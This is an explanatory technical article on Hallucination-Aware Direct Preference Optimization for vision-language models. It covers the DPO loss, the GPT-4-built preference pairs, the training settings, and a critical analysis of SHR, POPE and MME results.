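# Hallucination-Aware Direct Preference Optimization (HA-DPO) for vision-language models

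## What HA-DPO is and the loss it trains with

Hallucination-Aware Direct Preference Optimization (HA-DPO) trains vision-language models to describe images more accurately. Zhao, Wang and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced it in *Beyond Hallucinations* in November 2023 and revised the paper in February 2024. Each training example has an image, a prompt and two responses, one accurate and one containing invented content. Training raises the probability of the accurate response relative to the other.

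A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. In LLaVA, an early open model with a typical design, a pretrained vision encoder turns the image into feature vectors, a linear layer maps them into the word embedding space, and a language model processes them together with the prompt. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, attribute the errors of such models partly to limited training data. LLaVA learned to connect images with dialogue from only 150,000 synthetic conversations, while the text-only instruction dataset Flan has over 100 million examples.

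HA-DPO targets hallucinations in the sense of statements in the model's answer that do not match the image. If a photograph shows a white cat under a table, an answer that mentions a dog invents an object, "a black cat" gives a real object a wrong attribute, and "a cat on the table" states a wrong relation. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) uses the same three types, and *GLSim* (2025) illustrates the last two with a blue car described as red and a cat placed on a table instead of under it. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) also counts contradictions of world knowledge, such as mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids.

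These errors were common when HA-DPO appeared. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) estimated that about 30 percent of the text from InstructBLIP, then among the stronger open models, was hallucinated. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* reports that the problem persists in larger and more advanced models.

### The approaches HA-DPO set out to replace

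One existing remedy for hallucination was more supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of correct answers. This needs a lot of clean data: the LRV instruction dataset, built to make models more robust against hallucination, supplied 400,000 training examples, whereas HA-DPO uses about 16,000 pairs drawn from 2,000 images. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also gives the model only answers to imitate and doesn't directly show it which plausible wrong answers to avoid.

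Another remedy leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) does this in five stages. It extracts the key concepts from an answer, formulates questions about them, answers them from the image, turns the results into visual claims, and rewrites the original answer to fit those claims. It needs no training, and its intermediate steps can be inspected. But the underlying model still hallucinates at the same rate, so every answer has to pass through the pipeline.

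Two groups had tried learning from preferences before HA-DPO. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000, used them to train a separate reward model, and then optimized LLaVA against it with reinforcement learning. In early experiments the reward model was too weak to catch some hallucinations, so they gave it image captions and other known facts to judge by. Gunjal and colleagues had human annotators label segments of single responses as accurate or inaccurate, rather than compare pairs, and trained directly on the labels with a modified DPO loss. This loss also raises the probability of segments labelled accurate, so the HA-DPO paper is wrong to describe the method as training on rejected data only.

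HA-DPO keeps the pair and drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. GPT-4 takes over the work of the human annotators.

### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed DPO for text-only language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They wanted to avoid the usual procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which involves training several models and sampling new responses throughout training. Their derivation also works for images if the input includes the image along with the prompt.

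In the formulas below, m is the image, x is the text prompt and y is a response. The model in training is p, and the reference model p₀ is a frozen copy of it from before preference training. The chosen response is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. All logarithms are natural.

1. RLHF begins with a reward r(m, x, y) that scores responses, and looks for the model that maximizes

   average of r(m, x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

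KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. The coefficient β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could start producing responses for which the reward is unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring ones.

2. This problem has an exact solution. The best model p* takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by the reward:

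   p*(y | m, x) = p₀(y | m, x) · exp( r(m, x, y) / β ) / Z(m, x)

Z(m, x) is the normalising term that makes the probabilities sum to one. It sums over every possible response, so computing it exactly is impractical.

3. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the model:

   r(m, x, y) = β · log( p*(y | m, x) / p₀(y | m, x) ) + β · log Z(m, x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive when a response is more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative when it is less probable.

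4. A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a judge picks y⁺ over y⁻ as σ( r(m, x, y⁺) − r(m, x, y⁻) ), where σ is the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both responses answer the same prompt about the same image, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(m, x), and the subtraction removes it.

5. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply. Put the model in training in place of p*, ask for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most likely, and the loss for one pair is

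   L(DPO) = −log σ( β · log( p(y⁺ | m, x) / p₀(y⁺ | m, x) ) − β · log( p(y⁻ | m, x) / p₀(y⁻ | m, x) ) )

HA-DPO uses the standard DPO loss, conditioned on an image as well as the text prompt. The method's novelty is in its preference pairs, which GPT-4 corrects and rewrites so that the two responses differ in accuracy but not in style. Shanghai AI Laboratory built most of the training code on TRL, an existing library for preference training, and adapted it to MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

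The normalising terms in step 4 cancel only when both responses share one image. In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) criticise later methods that keep the response fixed and compare two images. The normalising terms then differ, and the derivation does not justify dropping them. This objection does not apply to HA-DPO, which compares two responses to the same image.

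The image appears in every term of the loss, but nothing in the loss forces the model to use it. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used this same loss to train a small model, Bunny-v1.0-3B, on 10,000 multimodal preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. On MMHal-Bench, a benchmark of open questions about images, the version trained without images scored about the same or slightly better. The model could evidently pick up what it learned from the wording of the responses alone.

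That experiment used pairs from Silkie, a dataset of responses from a dozen models. The responses in a pair can differ in many ways besides accuracy. HA-DPO's pairs offer fewer shortcuts of this kind but don't rule them out. A model could learn from text alone that "trees in the background" tends to appear in rejected descriptions, and stop mentioning trees whether or not the image contains any.

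### A worked example

Zhao's team set β to 0.1 for all three models. Training starts with the model identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them are zero. The initial loss is therefore −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693.

Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected response by 3. The accurate description is then about 7 times as probable as before, and the hallucinated one about one-twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss falls to −ln(0.622) = 0.474.

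The gradient shows what the next update will do with this pair:

∇L(DPO) = −β · σ( r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺) ) · ( ∇log p(y⁺ | m, x) − ∇log p(y⁻ | m, x) )

Here r̂ is the implicit reward. The last bracket directs the update towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The σ factor is a weight that shrinks as the model gets better at ordering the pair. It has fallen from σ(0) = 0.5 at the start to σ(−0.5) = 0.378, so the pair now affects the update about a quarter less. If the model had moved the wrong way, to a margin of −0.5, the weight would have risen to 0.622. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this weighting can make the model's text degenerate.

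The example also shows how β keeps the model near its starting point. With β = 1, the same two changes in log-probability would give a margin of 5 and a weight of 0.007. The pair would have almost stopped contributing to training well before the model had moved that far.

The loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 3 and the rejected one's falls by 8, the margin is still 0.5 and the loss is still 0.474, as in the earlier example, but the accurate description is now 20 times less probable than before.

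DPO can make the chosen response less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They found it even in a very simple setting, where they trained language models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped by as much as 0.84 on average, from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. The chosen response tends to lose more probability when the model's internal representations of the two responses are more alike. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also names similarity between the responses as an important cause. Wang and colleagues observed that the chosen response often becomes less likely during DPO in vision-language models too.

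The two responses in each HA-DPO pair describe the same image, answer the same prompt, and share a style and much of their content. This similarity makes them candidates for displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability during training. That is harmless if the probability goes to other accurate descriptions, but if it goes to new errors, they won't be visible in the falling loss. Anyone running the method should therefore track the log-probability of the chosen responses separately from the loss.

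### The auxiliary loss

HA-DPO can add a second term to the objective:

L(total) = L(DPO) + λ · L(aux), with L(aux) = −log p(y | m, x)

L(aux) is an ordinary language-modelling loss, averaged over examples from supervised fine-tuning data, where y is a reference answer and not part of a preference pair. It is meant to keep training stable and preserve the model's existing abilities while the preference term changes its behaviour. λ sets the weight of L(aux) in the total loss.

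The idea comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes PPO-ptx, a variant of the reinforcement learning that mixes in the original pretraining objective. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that this extra term was meant to repair the damage preference training had done to the model's performance on public language benchmarks. Setting the term's coefficient to zero gives plain PPO, just as λ = 0 gives plain DPO.

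The auxiliary term protects against likelihood displacement only indirectly, because it raises the probability of other answers to other prompts. A supervised term on the chosen responses would be more direct. Razin and colleagues tested a supervised term in safety training, where displacement had cut a model's refusals of unsafe requests from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Adding the term helped less than removing the pairs whose chosen and rejected responses were most similar.

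Only MiniGPT-4 was trained with the auxiliary loss, at λ = 0.5. The other two models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, used λ = 0, so their results come from image-conditioned DPO alone. MiniGPT-4 also had by far the largest reported gains on yes/no questions about objects, and some of that improvement may come from the additional supervised training rather than the preference pairs.

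## Building the preference pairs and running the training

HA-DPO's preference pairs come from 2,000 images in Visual Genome, a dataset of over 100,000 human-annotated photographs. An average image has 21 annotated objects, 18 attributes and 18 relations between pairs of objects. Annotators also drew boxes around regions and described each in a short phrase, such as "the woman is wearing goggles". Zhao and colleagues chose the dataset because these free-text phrases can cover details outside a fixed list of object categories.

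### From an image to a pair

The vision-language model first describes the image in detail, using beam search with five beams and no random sampling. Each image therefore yields one description, close to the model's most probable answer.

GPT-4 then checks this description sentence by sentence. It receives the region phrases and their coordinates but not the image. The prompt presents these annotations as ground truth, and GPT-4 labels each sentence as hallucination, correct or cannot judge. The last label is meant for subjective matters such as mood. GPT-4 rewrites the hallucinated sentences as if it were looking at the image and is supposed to leave the others unchanged. The original description becomes the rejected response, and the corrected one becomes the chosen response. The team needed this step because the models' detailed descriptions almost always contained a hallucination, which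 left too few accurate ones to use unedited.

Next, GPT-4 writes three versions of each of the two descriptions, with instructions not to change or add any detail. The 2,000 images therefore give 6,000 chosen and 6,000 rejected descriptions, and both descriptions in each pair are in GPT-4's prose.

Finally, GPT-4 turns the descriptions into questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. The team feeds these to the vision-language model and samples responses based on the answers. This adds about 10,000 question-answer pairs, so well over half of the training pairs are answers to questions rather than descriptions.

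Those questions may well be yes/no questions about objects. *Data Preparation*, the code repository's guide to its files, lists them under the name "pope_data.json", after the POPE benchmark, which consists entirely of such questions. The paper's diagram of the method also shows a trained model answering "Is there a tree in the image?" The format matters for judging the gains on POPE, but Zhao and colleagues do not specify it, and a file name and one diagram don't establish it for all 10,000 pairs.

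Each of the three models has its own dataset, with one file of descriptions and one of questions. The errors in MiniGPT-4's rejected descriptions are therefore its own, although GPT-4 has reworded the text around them.

### The skiing example

Zhao and colleagues show every step of the pipeline for one image, a skiing scene. The model described the scene in six sentences, paraphrased here with GPT-4's verdicts and corrections.

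| The model's sentence | GPT-4's verdict | Sentence in the corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| People are skiing down a snowy slope | Correct | Unchanged |
| They all wear ski gear, including helmets and goggles | Correct | Unchanged |
| One person stands at the top while the others ski down | Hallucination | A woman in ski gear smiles at the camera |
| Snow covers the slope and there are trees behind it | Hallucination | Four skiers are on a snowy hill |
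| The sky is blue, with some clouds | Hallucination | The skiers have helmets, goggles and ski poles |
| The mood is one of excitement and adventure | Correct | A winter sport scene, with skiers ready for an adventure |

GPT-4 bases all three hallucination verdicts on finding no annotation of the thing described. It rejects the trees because no region phrase mentions trees, and the sky because none mentions the sky or clouds. But annotators don't label everything in a photograph, and a background of trees and sky is easy to leave out. If the photograph does show them, this pair trains the model to avoid a true statement. The prompt makes this error likely because it offers "cannot judge" only for subjective matters, which leaves GPT-4 without a suitable verdict for an object that might be there but wasn't annotated.

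Some of GPT-4's verdicts are doubtful even when checked against the annotations. It rejects the snow-covered slope because no annotation mentions one, yet it accepts the first sentence because the annotations include skiers on a snowy hill. The first sentence says people are skiing down a slope, which may be wrong, since a region phrase whose box covers most of the picture reads "people are posing for the picture". The sentence stays in the corrected description, and one of the three accurate rewrites still has the skiers going downhill. So a chosen response can contain a hallucination, and a response can be rejected because of a sentence that is true.

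The team found that GPT-4, judging with only the annotations, was right 88.30 percent of the time. If that rate applies to each sentence and the errors are independent, a six-sentence description has about a 53 percent chance of receiving at least one wrong verdict. Errors probably cluster in poorly annotated images, which would lower the share of affected descriptions. For its evaluation, the team raised GPT-4's accuracy by adding human-written facts, but the prompt for building pairs contains only the region phrases.

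A noisy pair can still be useful. If GPT-4 wrongly rejects the trees but correctly rejects an invented person, the pair still favours the more accurate description overall. Errors would do damage if they were systematic, as they might be with backgrounds.

### Length

The accurate and false versions of the skiing description also differ in length. The three false rewrites have 83, 90 and 97 words, while the accurate ones all have fewer than 50. Most of this difference appeared during the rewriting, because the original description had 82 words and the corrected one 67. GPT-4 had replaced rejected sentences with facts already stated, so the corrected version mentioned the helmets and goggles in two sentences and the skiers on their hill in two more. When GPT-4 rewrote the corrected version, it merged these repetitions, but it expanded the false version with "lush trees" and skiers who "joyfully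 descend".

A model trained on pairs like this could lower the loss by writing shorter descriptions. These would probably contain fewer hallucinations because they make fewer claims, but the model would be no better at identifying what is in the image.

The example is more extreme than the dataset as a whole. *VaPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) compared the lengths of the responses in HA-DPO's published pairs. The rejected response was longer in 59 percent of them, by an average of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and the chosen response was longer in the other 41 percent, by an average of 15. Across all pairs, rejected responses were therefore only about 6 tokens longer on average. This bias is mild, but it may be larger among the descriptions if the average includes the short question-answer pairs.

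### Why GPT-4 rewrites both responses

After GPT-4 corrects the vision-language model's description, it rewrites both the original and the corrected version, a step meant to make their styles consistent. Without it, the rejected response would be in the model's own words, while GPT-4 would have written parts of the chosen one. The DPO loss falls as the model learns to favour the chosen response over the rejected one, whatever difference it relies on. Differences in style can run through a whole passage, whereas a hallucination may take up only a few words, so the model could lower the loss by learning to prefer GPT-4's prose to its own.

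Zhao and colleagues tested style control by training MiniGPT-4 for 500 steps with and without it. They measured repetition by dividing the number of distinct words in a description by its total number of words, and did the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The model scored 60.0 percent on single words before this training. After training at β = 0.1, it scored 56.8 percent with style control and 17.9 percent without it.

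At 17.9 percent, a hundred-word description contains about 18 different words. The model repeats the same word or sentence and eventually can't hold a normal conversation. This may be because the team made the descriptions with beam search, which looks for text to which the model assigns high probability. Without rewriting, the rejected responses are therefore close to the model's default way of writing. Training that lowers their probability also makes the model less likely to write its usual sentences, and the probability won't necessarily move to other fluent text.

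The team also plotted the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses during training. The two sets were clearly separated without style control and largely overlapped with it. This fits the explanation that the model had been telling the responses apart by style.

The ablation is good evidence that rewriting prevents collapse, at least in MiniGPT-4. It is weaker evidence that the model then learns to be accurate, because a fluent description can still be full of invented objects. According to *Data Preparation*, the team also added the auxiliary loss for MiniGPT-4 because its training needed further stabilizing.

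Rewriting doesn't make the two styles identical either. In the skiing example, all three false versions but none of the accurate ones end with a sentence about the exciting atmosphere. Wadhawan and colleagues measured the remaining difference across the dataset with word-level edit distance, the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other. HA-DPO's pairs had a distance of 49, against 6 for their own dataset. They built theirs in the opposite direction, starting from a correct answer and having GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, change only the words needed to make it wrong. In training runs on several datasets, they found that larger differences in style and length made models learn to rank the pairs correctly too early, a sign that the models were relying on superficial cues.

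Small edits also carry a risk, because likelihood displacement is most likely when the two responses are similar. HA-DPO's less closely matched pairs may suffer less from this, but nobody has compared the two kinds of pair for it in HA-DPO's setting. Text rewritten by GPT-4 is also off-policy, meaning that the model being trained would be unlikely to produce it. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) consider this a crucial factor in whether such training works.

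### Training settings

The training takes little compute. In the paper, the MiniGPT-4 run took about one to two hours on four A100 GPUs, and the LLaVA-1.5 run took less than an hour on eight. The InstructBLIP run also used four, for about half as many steps as MiniGPT-4. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each selected weight matrix. The rank is the inner dimension of each pair, so a higher rank means more trainable parameters.

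Only MiniGPT-4 used the auxiliary loss. The other settings are hard to determine because the released code doesn't match the first version of the paper.

| Model | Where the settings appear | LoRA rank | Learning rate | β | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | First version of the paper | 256 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,000 steps |
| MiniGPT-4 | Released code | 64 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,000 steps |
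| InstructBLIP | First version of the paper | 256 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 512 steps |
| LLaVA-1.5 | First version of the paper | 256 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | One pass through the data |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Released code | 128 | 0.000002 | 0.1 | One pass through the data |

The paper and the released code disagree most for LLaVA-1.5, where their learning rates differ by a factor of 50. The released command, reproduced in 421zuoduan's (2024) usage notes, *基于HA-DPO和LLaVA的代码库进行训练和测试*, also sets the LoRA rank to 128 and the scaling factor to 256, while the paper gives a rank of 256 and a scaling factor of 128. LoRA multiplies the output of its small matrices by the scaling factor divided by the rank, so the multiplier is 2 in the code and 0.5 in the paper.

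The size of the trained weights matches the rank in the code. The juliozhao account, which hosts the team's models, published a 640 MB adapter file in *hadpo-llava-1.5*. At two bytes per parameter, this is about 320 million parameters, which matches a rank of 128 if every linear layer of the 7-billion-parameter language model has an adapter. A rank of 256 would double the file size. The file size can't confirm the learning rate or the scaling factor, but the released command is a better starting point for reproducing the LLaVA-1.5 result, with the paper's settings as an alternative.

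With MiniGPT-4's released settings, each of eight GPUs processes one pair at a time and accumulates gradients over four rounds before each update. Each update therefore uses 32 pairs, and the full run uses 32,000, or roughly two passes through the 16,000 pairs. LLaVA-1.5 makes only one pass, so the models differ in the amount of preference training as well as in the auxiliary loss.

### The test of β

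Zhao and colleagues also varied β, the coefficient that keeps the trained model close to the reference model. On a subset of their evaluation images, they measured the Sentence-level Hallucination Ratio (SHR), the share of sentences in the model's descriptions that GPT-4 judges to be hallucinated. The last two columns give the repetition measure from the style ablation, where higher values mean less repetition.

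| β | SHR (%) | Distinct words (%) | Distinct four-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 87.9 |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 90.0 |
| 0.5 | 52.3 | 59.0 | 91.8 |
| 0.6 | 51.4 | 60.1 | 93.1 |
| 0.8 | 52.3 | 59.0 | 91.8 |
| 1.0 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 94.6 |

The team believes that a low β makes training unstable, so the model mostly learns noise, while a high β keeps the model too close to the reference model to learn to tell accurate text from hallucinated text. The SHR column fits this explanation, since SHR is lowest at β = 0.6 and higher on both sides.

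But the rows for 0.5 and 0.8 are identical, even in the two columns of repetition scores that the table above leaves out. Two separate training runs are very unlikely to match to the decimal on five measures, so one row is probably a copying error. The error is more likely in the 0.8 row, because it interrupts an otherwise steady rise in the share of distinct words. Without that row, the only evidence that a high β does harm is the single run at 1.0.

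The test also leaves out a β of 0.1, which was used for most of the main results. Hallucination was worst at 0.3, the lowest value tested, so 0.1 would do even worse if the trend continued. Training at 0.1 does not seem to make the model collapse, though. In the style ablation, MiniGPT-4 trained at 0.1 with style control had 56.8 percent distinct words, almost the same as the 56.7 percent at 0.3 in this test. It is unclear whether a β of 0.6 would have reduced hallucination further in the main experiments, and new users of the method would do well to test both 0.1 and 0.6 on their own model.

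## Measuring whether hallucination fell

Zhao and colleagues tested HA-DPO with SHR, their own metric for image descriptions, and with two existing yes/no benchmarks, POPE and MME. Descriptions improved only slightly. The main gain they reported, 35 points on POPE, was for a model that had been answering yes to nearly every question. Other groups later tested HA-DPO on LLaVA-1.5 and found some improvement on yes/no questions, but mostly little or none in descriptions.

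### How SHR works

The Sentence-level Hallucination Ratio is

   SHR = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

For image i, hᵢ is the number of hallucinated sentences in the model's description and sᵢ is the total number of sentences. The paper's explanation of the formula swaps the two symbols, but the appendix defines them correctly. The N = 200 images come from Visual Genome, and none appear in the training pairs. Because the formula adds up the sentences from all images before dividing, a long description affects the result more than a short one.

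As in the first two steps of building the pairs, the model describes the image and GPT-4 checks each sentence against the region phrases. This time GPT-4 labels the sentences but doesn't correct them.

In the paper's example, a model describes a street in four sentences. GPT-4 marks two as hallucinated: the first, which describes a street full of pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles, and the fourth, which describes bicycles throughout the scene. The annotations mention no bicycles, so the same error counts twice and the SHR for this image is 50 percent. The second sentence mentions a woman in a white dress who seems to be crossing the street. GPT-4 accepts it because the annotations include a woman walking, but its stated reason doesn't address the dress or the crossing.

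The team also wrote extra facts about each image to fill gaps in the region phrases. To measure the effect, they checked GPT-4's verdicts on about 250 sentences that three models had written about 20 images. GPT-4's accuracy was 88.30 percent without the facts and 95.84 percent with them. With the facts, 97.76 percent of the sentences it marked as hallucinations were hallucinations, and it caught 92.25 percent of all hallucinated sentences. It misses more hallucinations than it wrongly flags, so SHR is probably slightly too low. The facts may help less with other models, whose descriptions can mention things the team didn't record.

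SHR also isn't fully independent of the training data, because both rely on the same procedure. If HA-DPO trains a model to stop mentioning unlabelled background trees, the model's SHR may improve even where the trees are real. The extra facts reduce this problem only for the details they cover.

### What SHR covers

POPE consists of 9,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is in an image, and the correct answer to half of them is yes. The objects come from only 80 categories. Its three subsets differ only in the absent objects they ask about, which can be any object in the random subset, common objects in the popular subset, and objects that often appear together with something in the image in the adversarial subset. POPE can't detect a wrong colour, a wrong action or an invented object outside the 80 categories. SHR detects these errors, and it tests the model on free description,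 where the model has many more opportunities to invent things.

SHR doesn't measure how much a description leaves out. A model that wrote only "This is a street" would score close to zero. A sentence with one wrong colour counts the same as one with three invented people, and a model can lower its score by joining two faulty sentences into one. The formula includes sentences that GPT-4 can't judge in the total, so extra remarks about the mood of a scene also lower SHR.

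Scores from different judges aren't comparable. In *PLANE*, Yin, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three judges assess the same claims from one model's image descriptions. The hallucination rate was 34.0 percent with human judges, 32.8 percent with a Llama model trained for the task, and 54.8 percent with GPT-4. GPT-4's labels matched the humans' on only 71.81 percent of the claims. But when the team applied their method for reducing hallucination, the rate fell by 3.3 to 4.4 points under all three judges. A comparison under one judge can therefore be informative even if the measured rates are wrong, but anyone who changes the judge needs to score the original model again.

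*Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024), which introduces a training-free way to reduce hallucination, uses SHR on four models. It also reports words per image, sentences per image and a measure of repetition, which matter because OPERA, one of the methods compared, produced shorter descriptions. The four later studies that compare HA-DPO with other methods, described below, all use other benchmarks.

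### The SHR results

| Model | SHR before HA-DPO (%) | SHR after HA-DPO (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 47.3 | 44.4 | −2.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 51.2 | 49.1 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.7 | 34.0 | −2.7 |

Descriptions in the accuracy check typically had about four sentences, so LLaVA-1.5's improvement amounts to about one fewer hallucinated sentence in every nine descriptions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination remains severe.

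The paper gives no error bars, but a rough calculation is possible. With four sentences per image, each score rests on about 800 sentences. If these were independent, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be

   √( 0.367 × 0.633 / 800 + 0.340 × 0.660 / 800 ) ≈ 0.024

for LLaVA-1.5, or 2.4 points, and about 2.5 points for the other two models. Each improvement is therefore only about as large as its standard error. For LLaVA-1.5, the 95 percent interval runs from an improvement of about 7 points to a deterioration of 2.

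This estimate of the error is imprecise for two reasons. Sentences about the same image tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the true error larger than estimated. But both versions of a model describe the same 200 images, so a difficult image raises both scores, which makes the true error smaller. Analyzing the differences image by image would account for both effects.

The SHR results are weak evidence of a small improvement. All three models improved, but this would happen by chance one time in eight if training had no effect and the results were independent. They aren't quite independent, since the models share the same images and judge. A study that treated the sentences as independent would need about 1,200 images to detect a difference of 2.7 points with 80 percent power.

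In the test of β, MiniGPT-4's SHR after training was above 51 percent at every value, which is worse than the original model's 47.3 percent on the full set of images. The test used a subset of those images that may have been harder, but the paper gives no score for the original model on that subset, so the results don't show whether any of the training runs reduced hallucination.

### Taking apart the POPE gain

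MiniGPT-4's accuracy on the random subset of POPE rose from 51.13 to 86.13 percent after HA-DPO training. Before training, it answered yes to 98.66 percent of the questions. A program that always answered yes would score 50 percent, so the original model was barely using the image to choose its answer. After training, it answered yes to 42.20 percent of the questions.

The paper's table omits recall, which here is the share of present objects for which the model answers yes, but Shanghai AI Laboratory lists it in the code repository. Half of the questions are about absent objects, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of absent objects for which the model correctly answers no. Doubling the accuracy and subtracting the recall gives this second share.

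| Model and POPE subset | Accuracy (%) | Present objects recognised (%) | Absent objects rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, random | 51.1 → 86.1 | 99.8 → 78.3 | 2.5 → 93.9 |
| MiniGPT-4, adversarial | 51.3 → 75.7 | 99.7 → 78.3 | 2.9 → 73.0 |
| InstructBLIP, random | 88.7 → 89.8 | 93.9 → 86.1 | 83.5 → 93.6 |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 74.5 → 80.7 | 93.9 → 86.1 | 55.1 → 75.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 89.6 → 90.5 | 90.7 → 87.7 | 88.5 → 93.4 |
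| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 79.8 → 81.5 | 90.7 → 87.7 | 68.9 → 75.3 |

On the random subset of 3,000 questions, MiniGPT-4 gained 1,372 correct answers about absent objects and lost 322 about present ones. The net gain of 1,050 is the headline improvement of 35 percentage points. The other two models, which did not start with such an extreme bias, gained between 0.9 and 6.2 points across the three subsets.

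All three models became more inclined to answer no. This raises accuracy when a model has been saying yes too often, even if it gets no better at telling what is in the image. Signal detection theory has a measure, d′, that separates the two effects:

   d′ = z(share of present objects recognised) − z(share of absent objects wrongly accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. If a model only becomes more reluctant to say yes, d′ stays the same, provided its evidence for present and absent objects follows two normal curves of equal width.

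On the adversarial subset, d′ rises only from 1.81 to 1.84 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 1.68 to 1.77 for InstructBLIP. Both changes are within about one standard error. On the other two subsets, d′ rises by at most 0.14. Most of the two models' accuracy gain therefore comes from answering "no" more often.

MiniGPT-4's d′ rises from about 0.8 to 1.4 on the adversarial subset, so training seems to have done more than make it answer no more often. The first figure is uncertain because the original model answered no to only 48 of the 3,000 questions. The improvement could also come from the model learning to handle yes/no questions, through the question-answer pairs or the auxiliary loss. A better test would compare the probability that each version assigns to "yes" for present and absent objects, since that doesn't depend on the model's threshold for answering yes.

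F1, which combines precision and recall, obscures how poorly the original MiniGPT-4 did on POPE. The model scored 67.13 percent, but a model that always answers yes would score 66.7 percent.

### General ability on MME

MME is a benchmark of 14 yes/no tasks, ten on perception and four on cognition. Each image has two questions, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. A task's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. A model that always says yes gets 50 points out of 200 for a task, so correcting this bias also raises the MME score.

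| Model | Perception | Cognition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 733.79 → 1092.18 | 198.21 → 234.28 | 932.00 → 1326.46 |
| InstructBLIP | 1344.91 → 1416.23 | 232.50 → 233.21 | 1577.41 → 1649.44 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1510.74 → 1502.58 | 355.71 → 313.93 | 1866.45 → 1816.51 |

In Zhao and colleagues' table, the total score of LLaVA-1.5, the strongest of the three models, fell by 50 points. Most of the loss was in cognition, where its score fell by 12 percent. For this model, the table doesn't support their conclusion that general capabilities clearly improved. Their discussion of the results omits LLaVA-1.5 and gives figures for MiniGPT-4 that differ from those in the table. The table is the better source, since its totals for MiniGPT-4 match the abstract.

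Yin, Yu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on the four MME tasks most closely related to hallucination, averaging at least three runs. The total rose from 555.38 to 564.44 with HA-DPO, but the score for colour fell by 7 points. The original model's score for position alone had a standard deviation of 20 points between runs, so the total gain of 9 points is weak evidence of improvement. Liu and colleagues found a small drop on MMStar, a general benchmark of 1,500 questions, from 33.3 to 32.6.

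### Independent tests on LLaVA-1.5

Three benchmarks have become common for testing hallucination since HA-DPO appeared. AMBER has a description part and a yes/no part. The description part compares the objects a model mentions with detailed annotations of 1,004 images. Its hallucination rate is the share of descriptions with at least one invented object, and its coverage score measures how many of the annotated objects the model mentions. The yes/no questions cover objects, attributes and relations. Object HalBench also tests detailed descriptions for invented objects, usually with 300 cases. MMHal-Bench has 96 open questions about images. GPT-4 grades the answers from 0 to 6, and an answer graded below 3 counts as hallucinated.

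Yang and colleagues retested the released LLaVA-1.5-7B checkpoint, and Liu and colleagues also used the public weights. Yin, Yu and colleagues reproduced HA-DPO from the released code and added their own benchmark, GIFT, which breaks descriptions into claims about objects, attributes and relations and checks them against human annotations of 206 images. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, also list scores for HA-DPO but don't say whether they measured these themselves. Their table has HA-DPO's AMBER and MMHal-Bench scores swapped, which the table below corrects.

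| Benchmark and measure | Source | Original LLaVA-1.5-7B | With HA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination (%), lower is better | Yang and colleagues | 34.7 | 35.6 |
| The same | Yin, Yu and colleagues | 36.5 | 35.0 |
| Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination (%), lower is better | Yang and colleagues | 55.67 | 54.00 |
| The same | Liu and colleagues | 56.5 | 44.9 |
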